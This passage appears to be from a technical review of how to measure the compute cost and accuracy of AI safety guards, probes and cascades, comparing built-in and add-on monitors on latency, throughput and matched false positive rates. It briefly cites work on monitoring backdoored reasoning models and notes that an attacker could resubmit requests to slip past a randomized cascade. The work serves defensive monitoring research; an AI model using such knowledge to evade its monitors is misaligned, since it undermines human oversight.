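The new guard is 19 times as fast as the old one without batching and 11 times as fast when both guards use it. Batching alone makes the old guard 15 times as fast and the new one 8 times as fast. From the same four measurements, someone could report a 161-fold speedup by batching only the new guard, or a 1.3-fold speedup by batching only the old one.

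A developer who compares a carefully engineered built-in system with an old add-on guard is changing both the architecture and the quality of the engineering, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Anthropic's 43-fold cut partly reflects this problem, since updating the guard alone accounted for a 3-fold cut. The example also shows that architecture has no single effect on speed. The speed ratio between the two systems changes with batching, so the useful figure is the one for the way the operator will run the system.

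### LeanGuard: removing only the reasoning

In June 2026, Na tested whether guard models need to write out their reasoning. The training set, taken from GuardReasoner, has 127,465 conversations, each with a reasoning text and labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the response is harmful. Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both copies used the same data, optimiser and schedule, with one pass through the data and three random seeds. The score was the average F1 for the three labels over 13 test sets.

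| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

On the Llama model, the difference of 0.07 is well within the variation between seeds. The gap on T5 is much larger, but Na gives it less weight because T5 may be bad at writing long reasoning before a verdict. Two further tests suggest that the reasoning made no difference because the guard reaches its verdict first and then writes a justification. When the guard regenerated its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. A probe on the guard's activations also detected harm with as much confidence early in the reasoning as at the end.

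Na's released model, LeanGuard, is an *encoder*, which reads the whole text at once, so that each token can draw on those before and after it, and outputs labels directly without generating any text. It scores 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and 82.50 for the 3-billion-parameter one. When Na set the false positive rate at 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. However, this second comparison changes the architecture, size and original training as well as the reasoning. Na acknowledges this and claims only that a small encoder is sufficient.

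Training an encoder and a matched text-generating model as guards would show how much of LeanGuard's score comes from being an encoder. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe. The models in each pair differ only in which other tokens each token can draw on and in what they are trained to predict.

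The claim that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less compute is weaker than the accuracy result, because Na calculated it from a formula instead of measuring it. If the reasoning guard writes T tokens, the formula gives a compute ratio of (T + 1) × (ratio of model sizes). With 100 tokens, that is 101 × 3.1, or about 317, which the paper rounds to two orders of magnitude. But the formula counts a full pass over the input for every token written, as if the server kept no cache.

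With a cache, the 2N rule gives a much smaller number. The 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner writes 254 tokens on average, so for a 500-token exchange it would perform 2 × 1.24 billion × 754, or 1.87 trillion, operations. LeanGuard would perform 2 × 0.395 billion × 500, or 0.40 trillion, about a fifth as many. For a 50-token prompt, GuardReasoner would perform about 19 times as many operations as LeanGuard. A hundredfold difference in waiting time is plausible when the server handles one request at a time, because the reasoning guard has to fetch all its weights from memory for each token it writes. On a busy server the difference should be far smaller. Using vLLM, GuardReasoner's developers found that reasoning took about three times as long as labels alone at the same model size.

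Other controlled tests are more favorable to reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single dataset with and without reasoning. On standard safety tests, the average F1 was 0.841 with reasoning and 0.832 without. The gap was wider on custom policies that the guards had not seen in training, where the scores were 0.878 with reasoning and 0.845 without. Na's result is therefore best taken as applying to standard benchmarks with a fixed policy. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained one guard to work in both modes. It did as well on the standard tests with reasoning switched off (0.847) as with it on (0.846), which suggests that a guard can learn from reasoning during training without having to write any when it is used.

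### CoLaGuard: keeping the reasoning but not writing it

CoLaGuard, which Sai and colleagues published in May 2026, uses that idea. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's training set to write out its reasoning. They then replaced the written steps one by one with *latent* steps, in which the model's activations become its next input and it writes no words. The finished guard takes six latent steps and then writes its labels.

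CoLaGuard took 342.0 milliseconds per query, compared with 4,407.8 for GuardReasoner, a 12.9-fold speed-up, and used 12.9 tokens rather than 289.4. Their average F1 scores were almost identical, at 83.78 and 83.77. But the comparison was not perfectly matched, because GuardReasoner reasoned about three questions and CoLaGuard about two. To save on training, Sai and colleagues had dropped the question of whether the model refused, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Another team also found a speed-up, of 13.5-fold, in the *REALGUARD* tests, which ran inputs in batches of eight.

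CoLaGuard also beat Llama Guard 3 by 8.24 points, though Llama Guard 3 was about three times as fast. Here the two systems were trained on different data, which seems to explain most of the lead, because CoLaGuard was still 5.37 points ahead with all its latent steps switched off.

Sai and colleagues' system probably leads Llama Guard 3 by more than they report. They appear to have taken Llama Guard 3's scores from the GuardReasoner paper and put two of them in the wrong columns. They list 99.50 on a test set called Aegis, but the GuardReasoner paper gives 71.39 for Aegis and 99.50 for a different test. Correcting both entries raises the lead to about 10.3 points. Rerunning the baseline would have caught the error.

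### The cheapest overlay that is safe enough

LeanGuard and CoLaGuard show that "the overlay" has no fixed cost. The *REALGUARD* timings, all with inputs in batches of eight, give an idea of the range:

| Guard | Time per query | F1 on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 792 ms | 80.98 |
| CoLaGuard, 8 billion | 59 ms | 79.39 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion (loose reading) | 54 ms | 83.71 |
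| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 29 ms | 68.80 |
| REALGUARD, 1 billion | 27 ms | 79.31 |

The first guard takes 29 times as long as the last and scores 1.7 points higher on F1. Suppose a built-in system added 3 milliseconds on the same hardware. Its seller could truthfully say that an add-on takes 264 times as long or 9 times as long, depending on which guard was used for the comparison. A buyer who would accept either guard's accuracy should consider only the comparison with the faster guard.

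The tester should first set a safety target, defined as a minimum recall at a maximum false positive rate, and then use the cheapest add-on system that meets it as the baseline. Choosing by cost first could select a system that misses the target, as Llama Guard 3 might here. The built-in system should be chosen by the same rule.

The candidates should include cascades. If the 1-billion-parameter REALGUARD checked every query and passed 5% of them to the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, the average time would be 27 + 0.05 × 792, or about 67 milliseconds. That is about a twelfth of the average time if GuardReasoner checked every query, though the tester would have to check that the pair still meets the target. A cascade that begins with a probe is not a pure overlay, so it belongs in the arm that combines built-in and add-on safety.

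### When exact matching is impossible

Developers of native systems can object that the two sides can't be matched exactly, because refusal training changes the base model itself and a probe learns from activations that a guard has no access to. A recipe that suits one design may work less well for the other. Limited access can also rule out some comparisons. *ReasoningGuard* (2025), which presents a defence that steers a model while it answers, left out direct comparisons with training-based defences when it tested more families of models, citing closed training data and too little computing power.

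The objection to exact matching is right, but it does not excuse a weak baseline. Both systems can still be given the same budget of labelled examples, chip-hours, tuning trials and engineers' time, used in whatever way suits each design. GuardReasoner did not give its baseline an equal budget. Its 1-billion version took 10.0 chip-hours to train and the label-only baseline took 6.7, so the baseline could have had about 50% more training. When both systems share a recipe, another safeguard is to check that each performs well for its type, as Weller and colleagues did. Before comparing their encoders with their text-generating models, they checked that each kind was among the best open models of its size, which makes it less likely that the recipe favoured one of them.

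A comparison of each side's best system should appear alongside the controlled result, not replace it. In LeanGuard's controlled test, removing the reasoning changed F1 from 81.35 to 81.42, so the reasoning made no measurable difference. When the best systems were compared, LeanGuard scored 82.90 and the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.05, which is what someone choosing a guard needs to know. That 0.85-point gap can't be attributed to removing the reasoning, because the controlled test does not support a gain of that size. For a native system, the controlled test might compare a probe with a guard trained on the same examples, while the best-system test would compare the developer's best native system with the cheapest overlay that meets the target.

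## How is the added compute of a safety system measured?

Even with a well-matched baseline, the choice of unit can determine which system appears to add less compute. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the overhead of three monitors on the same base models. The base models take 4.91 seconds on average to produce an answer. InertiaGuard is built-in and takes repeated readings from the base model as it reasons. The other two monitors are separate general-purpose models that evaluate the reasoning.

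| Monitor | Added delay | Added chips | Chip-seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InertiaGuard | 0.81 s | 0 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reads text) | 1.42 s | 2 | 2.84 |
| GLM-4.5V (reads text and images) | 0.14 s | 4 | 0.56 |

The last column multiplies each delay by the number of chips in use. GLM-4.5V adds the least delay but needs the most hardware. If an operator runs only one copy of the base model, the four extra chips are idle about 97% of the time. But the monitor can serve about 35 copies, and at that scale it adds only 11% to total chip time, compared with 16% for InertiaGuard. The separate monitors also had the advantage of running in vLLM, whereas the base model and InertiaGuard ran in Hugging Face Transformers, a research library that is usually slower.

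### Operations and parameters

Counting operations requires no hardware and gives everyone the same answer. The linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues needs only 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small guard model. The count leaves out memory, data movement and time the chip spends waiting.

A native design can compare well on operations but less well on memory. *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) modifies the three layers of Llama-3.1-8B whose activations best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each layer of a language model contains a block, called an MLP, that processes every token separately. In each of these three layers, *UpSafe°C* adds three copies of the block and trains them on harmful requests. A small router then sends each token through two of the four blocks, one more than in the original model.

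This adds 7.3% to the operations and 6.6% to the parameters used per token. Stored parameters grow by 19.8%, or 1.59 billion, which take up about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. The effect on speed probably depends on how many people are using the model at once. With one user, the chip fetches only the blocks the router selects. With many users, different tokens need different blocks, so the chip may have to fetch nearly all the added weights at every step. Sun and colleagues note that latency also depends on the implementation and the hardware.

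An overlay can need fewer operations than a native design. Sun and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as a filter on prompts. The filter roughly doubles the computation for the prompt and adds none for the answer, whereas *UpSafe°C*, the native design, adds about 7% to both. If the server caches the guard's own instructions, the filter needs fewer operations whenever the prompt is less than about 7% of the exchange. But the filter protected less well on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where 79.6% of responses were safe, compared with 90.8% for *UpSafe°C*.

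### Why a nearly free probe takes time

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared probes with the common arrangement of having a guard check the prompt before the base model starts. Their probes read the activations of the base model, Llama-3.2-3B, at every token and layer. The pooling probe combines these into one list of numbers by averaging them or taking the largest values. The scoring probe learns how much weight to give each token and layer. The attention probe, which has up to 35 million parameters, also relates tokens and layers to one another. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed 2,000 user prompts of up to 512 tokens, one at a time, with the base model producing one token of output for each.

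| System | Time per prompt | Added time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 26.4 ms | | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 12% | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring probe | 30.9 ms | 17% | 6.7 GB |
| With attention probe | 40.3 ms | 52% | 7.0 GB |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.78 billion) | 88.3 ms | 234% | 8.0 GB |
| After WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 280% | 21.1 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 366% | 22.8 GB |

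The probes are clearly faster than the guards, but much slower than expected from their operation counts. Pooling takes roughly 90,000 operations per token, about 0.001% of the base model's operations, yet it added 12% to the time. The attention probe was the most accurate but also the slowest, adding 52%. On ToxicChat, its F1 was 84.5, compared with 80.5 for the scoring probe and 73.5 for the pooling probe. A developer who reports the attention probe's accuracy should therefore also report the time it adds.

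*PGuard* describes where such time goes. A graphics chip runs each operation as a small program called a kernel, and launching a kernel takes time even if it does little arithmetic. The detector also keeps a running summary of the conversation, and updating it one token at a time delayed the otherwise parallel prefill. The base model's next operations could also start late whenever the server's main processor had to exchange data with the graphics chip and wait for it.

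The team reduced all three delays. They rewrote the summary so that the chip could compute it in parallel, and they kept most of the bookkeeping on the chip. They merged the 18 small matrix multiplications of nine classifiers into two. They also computed a risk score only at selected tokens. Scoring every tenth token, for example, removes about 90% of the scoring work. An unoptimised probe could therefore have a much larger overhead than an optimised one with the same operation count.

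Some native detectors add a lot of compute. GradSafe uses the base model's gradients, which requires an extra backward pass through the network. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that GradSafe takes 200 milliseconds per case, compared with 31.9 for Llama Guard 3.

The percentages in Meyoyan and Del Corro's test would be far lower for a chatbot, because the test includes almost no decode. If each token after the first took 20 milliseconds, a 200-token answer would take about 4 seconds. Llama Guard 3's 97 milliseconds would then add 2.4% instead of 366%, and the pooling probe's overhead would fall from 12% to 0.08%. The guard would still add 30 times as much delay as the probe, but neither delay would matter much to the user.

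The guard's weights need the same amount of memory however long the answers are. Llama Guard 3 raised peak memory from 6.5 to 22.8 gigabytes. On a chip with 80 gigabytes, that would leave 57 gigabytes instead of 73.5 for the caches of users' conversations. If memory limits the number of simultaneous users, the chip could serve about 22% fewer, even when the guard is idle.

### Delay

Users experience two kinds of delay. *Time to first token* is the wait before the answer starts, and *time per output token* is the average gap between tokens after that. A guard that must approve the prompt before the base model starts lengthens only the initial wait. A detector that checks the answer as it appears can lengthen every gap. With *ADTGuard* (2026), a native detector, the server holds back each new token until the detector approves it. If each check took 2 milliseconds, the first token would be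 2 milliseconds late, but a 500-token answer would finish one second late.

The number of checks matters as much as the speed of each one. Certain tokens mark the start of a chat model's turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that inserting these tokens in the middle of an answer produces activations that clearly separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Their system inserts the tokens in a temporary branch, reads the activations with a linear probe and discards the branch. The base model has already cached everything up to that point, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, regardless of the answer's length. An 8-billion-parameter guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read a 10,000-token answer.

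For a single check, the probe is therefore about 20 times as fast. But in the tests against jailbreak prompts, the probe ran every 25 tokens. For a 10,000-token answer, that is 400 checks taking 10 seconds, while a guard that reads the finished answer once still takes half a second. If the guard also ran every 25 tokens and started from the beginning each time, it would need about 100 seconds. So the probe can be 20 times slower than the guard or 10 times faster, depending on how often the guard runs. Checking during generation does have a benefit, since a guard that waits for the end cannot stop harmful text that the user has already seen.

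Each check takes about as long as producing one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the time needed to generate the answer. Another tested version has no probe. Instead, the base model continues the branch for up to 20 tokens, which shows whether it refuses. On the same schedule, this could increase the number of tokens generated by up to 80%.

An average doesn't show how slow the slowest calls are. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on guarding AI agents, reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per guard call and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 milliseconds, so one call in ten took at least that long. If an agent makes ten calls in a row and their times are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is that slow.

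Cascades need particular care because the median latency can leave out the time added by later stages. Suppose a probe takes 3 milliseconds and passes 5.5% of requests to a guard that takes another 500. The median and the 90th percentile are both 3 milliseconds, the mean is about 30, and the 99th percentile is 503.

### Checks that run in parallel

If the base model takes B seconds and a check takes G seconds, running one after the other takes B + G seconds. Running them at the same time on separate hardware takes only as long as the slower of the two. A check that finishes before the answer then adds no delay, but it still adds compute.

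*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports such a case. The system uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on text that it cannot read. Three guardrails ran alongside a base model that was producing 200 tokens, and all three finished before the answer was ready, so they added no latency. Yet Llama Guard, when run separately, took up about 140 gibibytes of memory and a second H200 chip, which doubled the number of chips.

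Running the guard and the base model in parallel can use more total compute than running the guard first, because the base model starts work on prompts that the guard then blocks. This adds little compute in ordinary traffic, where few prompts are harmful, but it can distort a test in which half the prompts are harmful.

### Tokens, energy and money

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured tokens, delay and energy for 11 defences on six open models, using ordinary requests from the Open Assistant dataset. The table gives some of the per-request averages for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is a cost estimate. It assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as in Anthropic's list prices, and that the guard's tokens cost the same as the base model's.

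| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Delay | Energy | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 s | 3,005 J | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 12.4 s | 2,988 J | 1.27 |
| Safe examples in the prompt | 120 | 408 | 10.2 s | 2,476 J | 0.84 |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 s | 17,883 J | 5.98 |

Llama Guard increases the number of input tokens about 12-fold, but delay and energy use stay the same. The server spends nearly all its time on decode (generating output tokens), so 700 more input tokens add little to either. On the four other models for which the researchers report delay, Llama Guard added 0.06 to 0.31 seconds. A customer who pays by the token would still pay about 27% more. For SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt, every measure rises about sixfold.

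Putting safe examples in the prompt seems to use less compute than having no defence, but only because the answers were 19% shorter. Shorter answers are not necessarily an improvement, because refusals are short too, and a system that refused everything would use the least compute. For example, retokenization, a defence that splits words into unusual pieces, cut the delay on Phi-3.5-mini from 19.5 to 10.1 seconds, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model fully refused from 2.8% to 40.2%.

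With another defence, a filter that blocks unusual-looking text, 42.9% of harmless requests to Llama were fully refused, yet the average output grew from 504 to 544 tokens. Blocking so many requests should have lowered the average. The compute figures may therefore cover only the requests that got through, which would hide the filter's effect on the rest.

Measuring energy adds little when comparing defences on the same model, because the chip drew roughly 240 watts with almost all of them. It is more useful for comparing models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, took twice as long per request as Llama but used 28% less energy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues caution that all these figures depend on batch size, caching and the serving system, and should be read as relative.

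Token use also rose much more than delay in a small test of NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit for adding checks around a model. In March 2026, the blogger zihaoliu, in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, sent the same 500 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, once with NeMo Guardrails and once with only safety instructions in the prompt. NeMo makes three model calls per request, one to check the input, one to answer and one to check the output. With NeMo, the median delay was 443 milliseconds (6.8%) longer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average token use was 65% higher, rising from 656 to 1,084.

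The rise in delay was small partly because half of the test prompts were attacks. On direct attacks, NeMo was slightly faster than the instructions alone (1,638 milliseconds compared with 1,756) because it blocked them before the model answered. On harmless prompts, it added about 600 to 960 milliseconds. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so ordinary users would probably see a longer delay than the overall median. zihaoliu also waited 40 seconds between requests to stay within the provider's limits, and expects the delay to be worse when many requests compete for the same service.

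The same test included a rival library, Guardrails AI, but there is no token figure for that library because its internal calls bypassed the tool that counted tokens. The provider's bill would be a more reliable source, since it includes calls that the tester's own software misses.

### Throughput under load

The cost of running a large service depends on how many requests each chip can handle, which is hard to estimate by timing requests one at a time. Decoding for a single user leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle, so an added check may use only spare capacity. On a full server, the same check takes capacity away from other users.

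A simple queueing model shows how load changes the result. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, requests arrive at random, and each takes 100 milliseconds on average, with random variation. The average time in the system, including waiting, is the average service time divided by the share of time the server is free. Suppose a safety check then lengthens the service time by 10%.

| Load before the check | Without check | With check |
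|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 ms | 124 ms |
| 90% | 1 second | 11 seconds |

Delay grows by 11% on the quiet server but 11-fold on the busy one, which is now occupied 99% of the time, so long queues form. Real servers process many requests together and are less extreme, but they also slow down sharply near their limit. In practice the operator would buy more hardware, so it is more useful to measure how much extra hardware the safety system requires.

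In the 2026 thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, security components added 28.4% to the time per request. The thesis also reports a throughput test of the same Llama model, in which the server handled 14.1 requests per second without the filters and 11.7 with them, a loss of 17%. Serving the original traffic with the filters on would therefore take about 20% more hardware (14.1/11.7 ≈ 1.2). The filters' time grows in proportion to text length, but the base model's grows faster, so the time overhead falls from about 28% at 2,048 tokens to about 12% at 8,192.

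The 28.4% itself depends on what counts as part of the safety system:

| Component | Time | Share of the 310 ms base time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for unusual text | 42 ms | 13.5% |
| Content moderation | 28 ms | 9.0% |
| Signing of tool calls | 0.08 ms | 0.03% |
| Computing metrics | 15 ms | 4.8% |
| Logging and storage | 3 ms | 1.0% |

The total without the last two rows is 22.6%. Neither total includes the isolated container in which the system runs any code the model writes. Starting a container takes about 50 milliseconds if the operator keeps a pool ready, which would bring the overhead for requests that run such code to about 45%.

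A workable rule is to count whatever would disappear if the operator switched off the safety system. This includes logs of blocked requests, but not logs the operator would keep anyway. The tester should apply the same rule to both systems and publish each component of the total, so that readers who disagree about what to count can calculate their own.

### A measuring procedure

MLPerf Inference, the industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, is an established template for this kind of test. In its server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the benchmark measures latency-bounded throughput, the highest request rate at which the system keeps its slowest responses within a set time limit. For language models, there are limits on both time to first token and time per output token. These limits prevent testers from inflating throughput by making users wait. The overhead of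 a safety system, whether built-in or add-on, is then the base model's rate divided by the protected model's rate, minus one.

1. Give each system the same total number of chips, and let its developer decide how to use them. A guard on a second chip then counts as hardware, even if it adds no delay.
2. Take prompt lengths, answer lengths and the share of harmful requests from real traffic. Run the test once with answer lengths fixed, so that short answers and refusals don't hide the cost of the checks, and once with answers of natural length to estimate the actual bill.
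3. Send warm-up requests and discard their timings, because the software may still be compiling kernels and filling caches. Use new prompts afterwards. If the server has already cached a prompt, prefill will look almost free.
4. Test several load levels, from a nearly idle server to the highest rate that meets the limits. The *Persona Guardrail* team, for example, tested from 5 to 50 queries per second against a target of 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile. At each level, record the median and the 99th percentile of both kinds of delay, along with memory, energy and tokens.
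5. Run the base model with and without the safety system in pairs, and alternate the order: without, with, with, without. If the chip slows steadily as it heats up, this order affects both equally.
6. Repeat the whole round many times, and calculate the ratio of protected to unprotected cost in each round.

The final figure should be an interval for that ratio. Suppose ten rounds give an average ratio of 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between rounds. The standard error is 0.02/√10, or 0.0063, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.016 to 1.044, which is an overhead of 1.6% to 4.4%. An interval is more informative than a significance test alone. The NeMo result was not significant, but the test could easily have missed a real delay of several hundred milliseconds.

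The tester should also use the same procedure to compare the base model with itself, with no safety system on either side. The true ratio is exactly 1, so any departure from it is the *noise floor* of the equipment. If these runs often differ by 2%, a single round cannot detect an overhead of 1%. With a standard deviation of 0.02 between rounds, the tester needs about 60 rounds to measure an overhead to within half a percentage point. A developer who uses timings to claim an overhead of about 1% needs at least that precision.

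## How can safety and accuracy be compared fairly?

A filter that lets everything through adds almost no overhead, so an overhead figure is of little use without an accuracy figure. Lower overhead is useful only if the system does the job as well as the alternative.

Many published comparisons rely on F1 to show that two systems are equally accurate. But systems with the same F1 can behave very differently. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the real service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful:

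| | Harmful caught in test | Harmless flagged in test | F1 | Harmless requests blocked in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 99,900 |
| System B | 820 | 2 | 0.90 | about 2,000 |

System A catches somewhat more harm but blocks 50 times as many harmless requests. Few operators would regard the two as interchangeable.

The AUC has a similar weakness, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. For example, one detector might score 90% of harmful cases above every harmless case and the other 10% at random. Another might score every harmful case above 95% of harmless cases but below the remaining 5%. Both would have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first would catch about 90% of harmful cases and the second would catch none. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports an AUC of 0.962 for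 a detector that reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.908 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. This sizeable lead doesn't show which detector would catch more harmful cases at a strict threshold.

### Matching the false positive rate

A better method is to set both systems to the same false positive rate on harmless requests and then compare their recall. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the service above blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, and at 1% it blocks about 10,000. If the system catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests at both settings, 47% of the blocked requests are harmful at the 0.1% rate and only 8% at the 1% rate.

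To match the detectors' false-alarm rates, the tester scores the same ordinary requests with both, using only requests that neither system saw in training. The tester sets each detector's threshold so that 0.1% of these requests score above it, then runs both detectors on the harmful cases without changing the thresholds.

The sample of harmless requests has to be large. With 10,000 requests, only ten lie above the threshold, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) shows this effect with a different kind of detector. Its thresholds were set to give a false positive rate of 5%, but the actual rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6% over 20 random splits of the data into parts of 200 and 800.

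Comparing two detectors at the same numerical threshold is unfair, because a score of 0.5 from one model may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold across the models, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another's threshold. In *GuardNet* (2026), changing the threshold alone raised a jailbreak detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. The test had only 50 cases, but the increase is larger than almost any difference between guards in the last two sections.

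Using default settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 as released on public test sets and found a false positive rate of 2.4% on one set of prompts and 35.3% on one set of responses. The harmless cases in such sets are often deliberately borderline, so the tester should set the threshold using ordinary traffic and report results on borderline cases separately.

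Comparing guards at the same strict false positive rate can reverse their ranking. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at the default threshold the reasoning guard flagged 15.3% of harmless cases. When the researchers tightened the threshold to a false positive rate of 1%, its recall fell from 76.9% to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% at the same rate without reasoning. Na found a gap in the same direction between LeanGuard and a reasoning guard.

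The cause seems to be overconfidence. In one example, the guard gave a harmless input a 9% chance of being unsafe before it began reasoning and 99% by the end. After reasoning, false alarms and correct detections both score near 100%, so no threshold can separate them. The problem also affects guards that don't reason. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the most accurate guards tested, had less reliable confidence scores than a new design.

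Some guards output only a verdict, or a few coarse levels of confidence, and can't be tuned to an exact false positive rate. The simplest solution is to measure such a guard's false positive rate and tune the other system to match it. Averaging several runs can also give finer scores. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a single run of GPT-4o lost too much recall at a strict setting, but the average of three runs caught 73.2% of positive cases at a false positive rate of 0.5%. *ConformalGuard* also advises setting the threshold again after any change to the model or its prompt. A probe's threshold would therefore need to be reset after every update to the base model.

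### Comparing refusals with flags

Unlike a classifier, refusal training has no score or threshold. It changes what the model writes, so the two have to be compared on what users receive.

Wang and colleagues evaluate guardrails on security, efficiency (the added computation) and utility (the false positive rate on harmless requests). For a guardrail that checks prompts, they measure security by the share of malicious requests it classifies as harmless. This works well for comparing two guardrails, but it can mislead when one of the systems is a trained model.

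Comparing a model's refusal rate with a guard's catch rate can mislead, because the model behind the guard may also refuse harmful requests. Suppose a refusal-trained model refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful requests, which leaves 50 harmful answers. A guard on another version of the model catches 90% of the same requests and lets 100 through. If the model behind the guard refuses 60 of those, 40 harmful answers remain.

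The tester should therefore score each complete system on how many harmful answers it delivers, how many harmless requests it refuses, and how good its remaining answers are. The matching rule still applies, so if the refusal-trained model refuses 0.3% of ordinary requests, the tester adjusts the guard until the guarded model as a whole also refuses 0.3%, then counts the harmful answers from each system. A refusal-trained model may also give vague or partial answers, so the judge should assess whether an answer would help someone do harm, not just look for the wording of a refusal.

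The test should compare answer quality because refusal training can weaken a model at unrelated tasks, whereas a guard doesn't change the answers it lets through. It should use only requests that both systems answered, since a system could otherwise raise its average by refusing difficult questions. The graders should not know which system wrote which answer.

Reporting these outcomes separately is better than combining them into one score, because operators value them differently. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guardrails for models that control robots, keeping the agent fixed. It found a consistent trade-off between defence, usability and efficiency.

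### The cost-accuracy frontier

Most systems can run at several costs. For example, a cascade can escalate more or fewer cases, and a guard comes in several sizes. If the tester plots every version by its cost and error rate, some are more expensive and less accurate than another version. The remaining versions form the *cost-accuracy frontier*.

A claim that a native system is 20 times cheaper should refer to the horizontal distance between the two systems' frontiers, which is the gap in cost at the same accuracy. If the tester compares a cheap probe with a large guard that catches more harm, the ratio reflects both a saving in cost and a loss of safety.

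An operator can also achieve costs and error rates between those of two settings by randomly choosing which setting handles each request. If one setting costs 1 unit with a 4% error rate and another costs 9 units with 2%, sending half the requests to each costs 5 units on average, with an error rate of 3%. A third setting that costs 5 units is worth having only if its error rate is below 3%. Kramár and colleagues use this reasoning to draw the frontier for their cascades. They also warn that an attacker could exploit the randomness by resubmitting a request until it gets through.

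Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe with adjustable compute. Its first term is an ordinary linear probe. The second adds the effects of pairs of activations, and later terms add larger combinations, up to groups of five. An operator can stop after any term, or let the probe stop automatically once its confidence is high enough. Using all five terms instead of one raised test-set F1 by 0.04 to 1.35 points, depending on the base model. For these probes, the frontier of accuracy against compute is nearly flat, because a linear probe gives most of the available accuracy.

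### Cheap monitors: accuracy as an equivalent size

A 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham and colleagues comes close to a comparison at equal accuracy. The researchers trained separate classifiers of four sizes that used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the base model. They tested several native detectors to see which size of separate classifier each one matched.

The task was to spot requests for information about biological weapons. All the trained detectors learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test cases were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier Anthropic system. The models came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

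The researchers measured accuracy with a version of the AUC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Rates below 1% make up half of this measure but only a hundredth of the ordinary AUC. The measure is also less noisy than recall at a single threshold.

Some native detectors were linear probes. The simplest averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt had little effect. Another scored every token, kept a moving average in which each new score counted for half, and used the highest value that average reached. If four consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the moving average peaks at 0.94, while a plain average of the scores is 0.004. A third probe read the activations after an added question about whether the prompt was harmful.

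The other native design reused the base model up to its last layer and retrained a copy of that layer as a classifier. The original layer still produced the answers, so the retraining could not affect them.

The retrained layer did slightly better than the separate classifier that costs 25% as much as the base model. The moving-average probe fell between the 2% and 9% classifiers, and the researchers describe it as comparable to the 2% one. The plain-average probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier. For the native detectors, the table uses the researchers' illustrative costs because they kept the real figures confidential. The last two columns are calculated from the costs.

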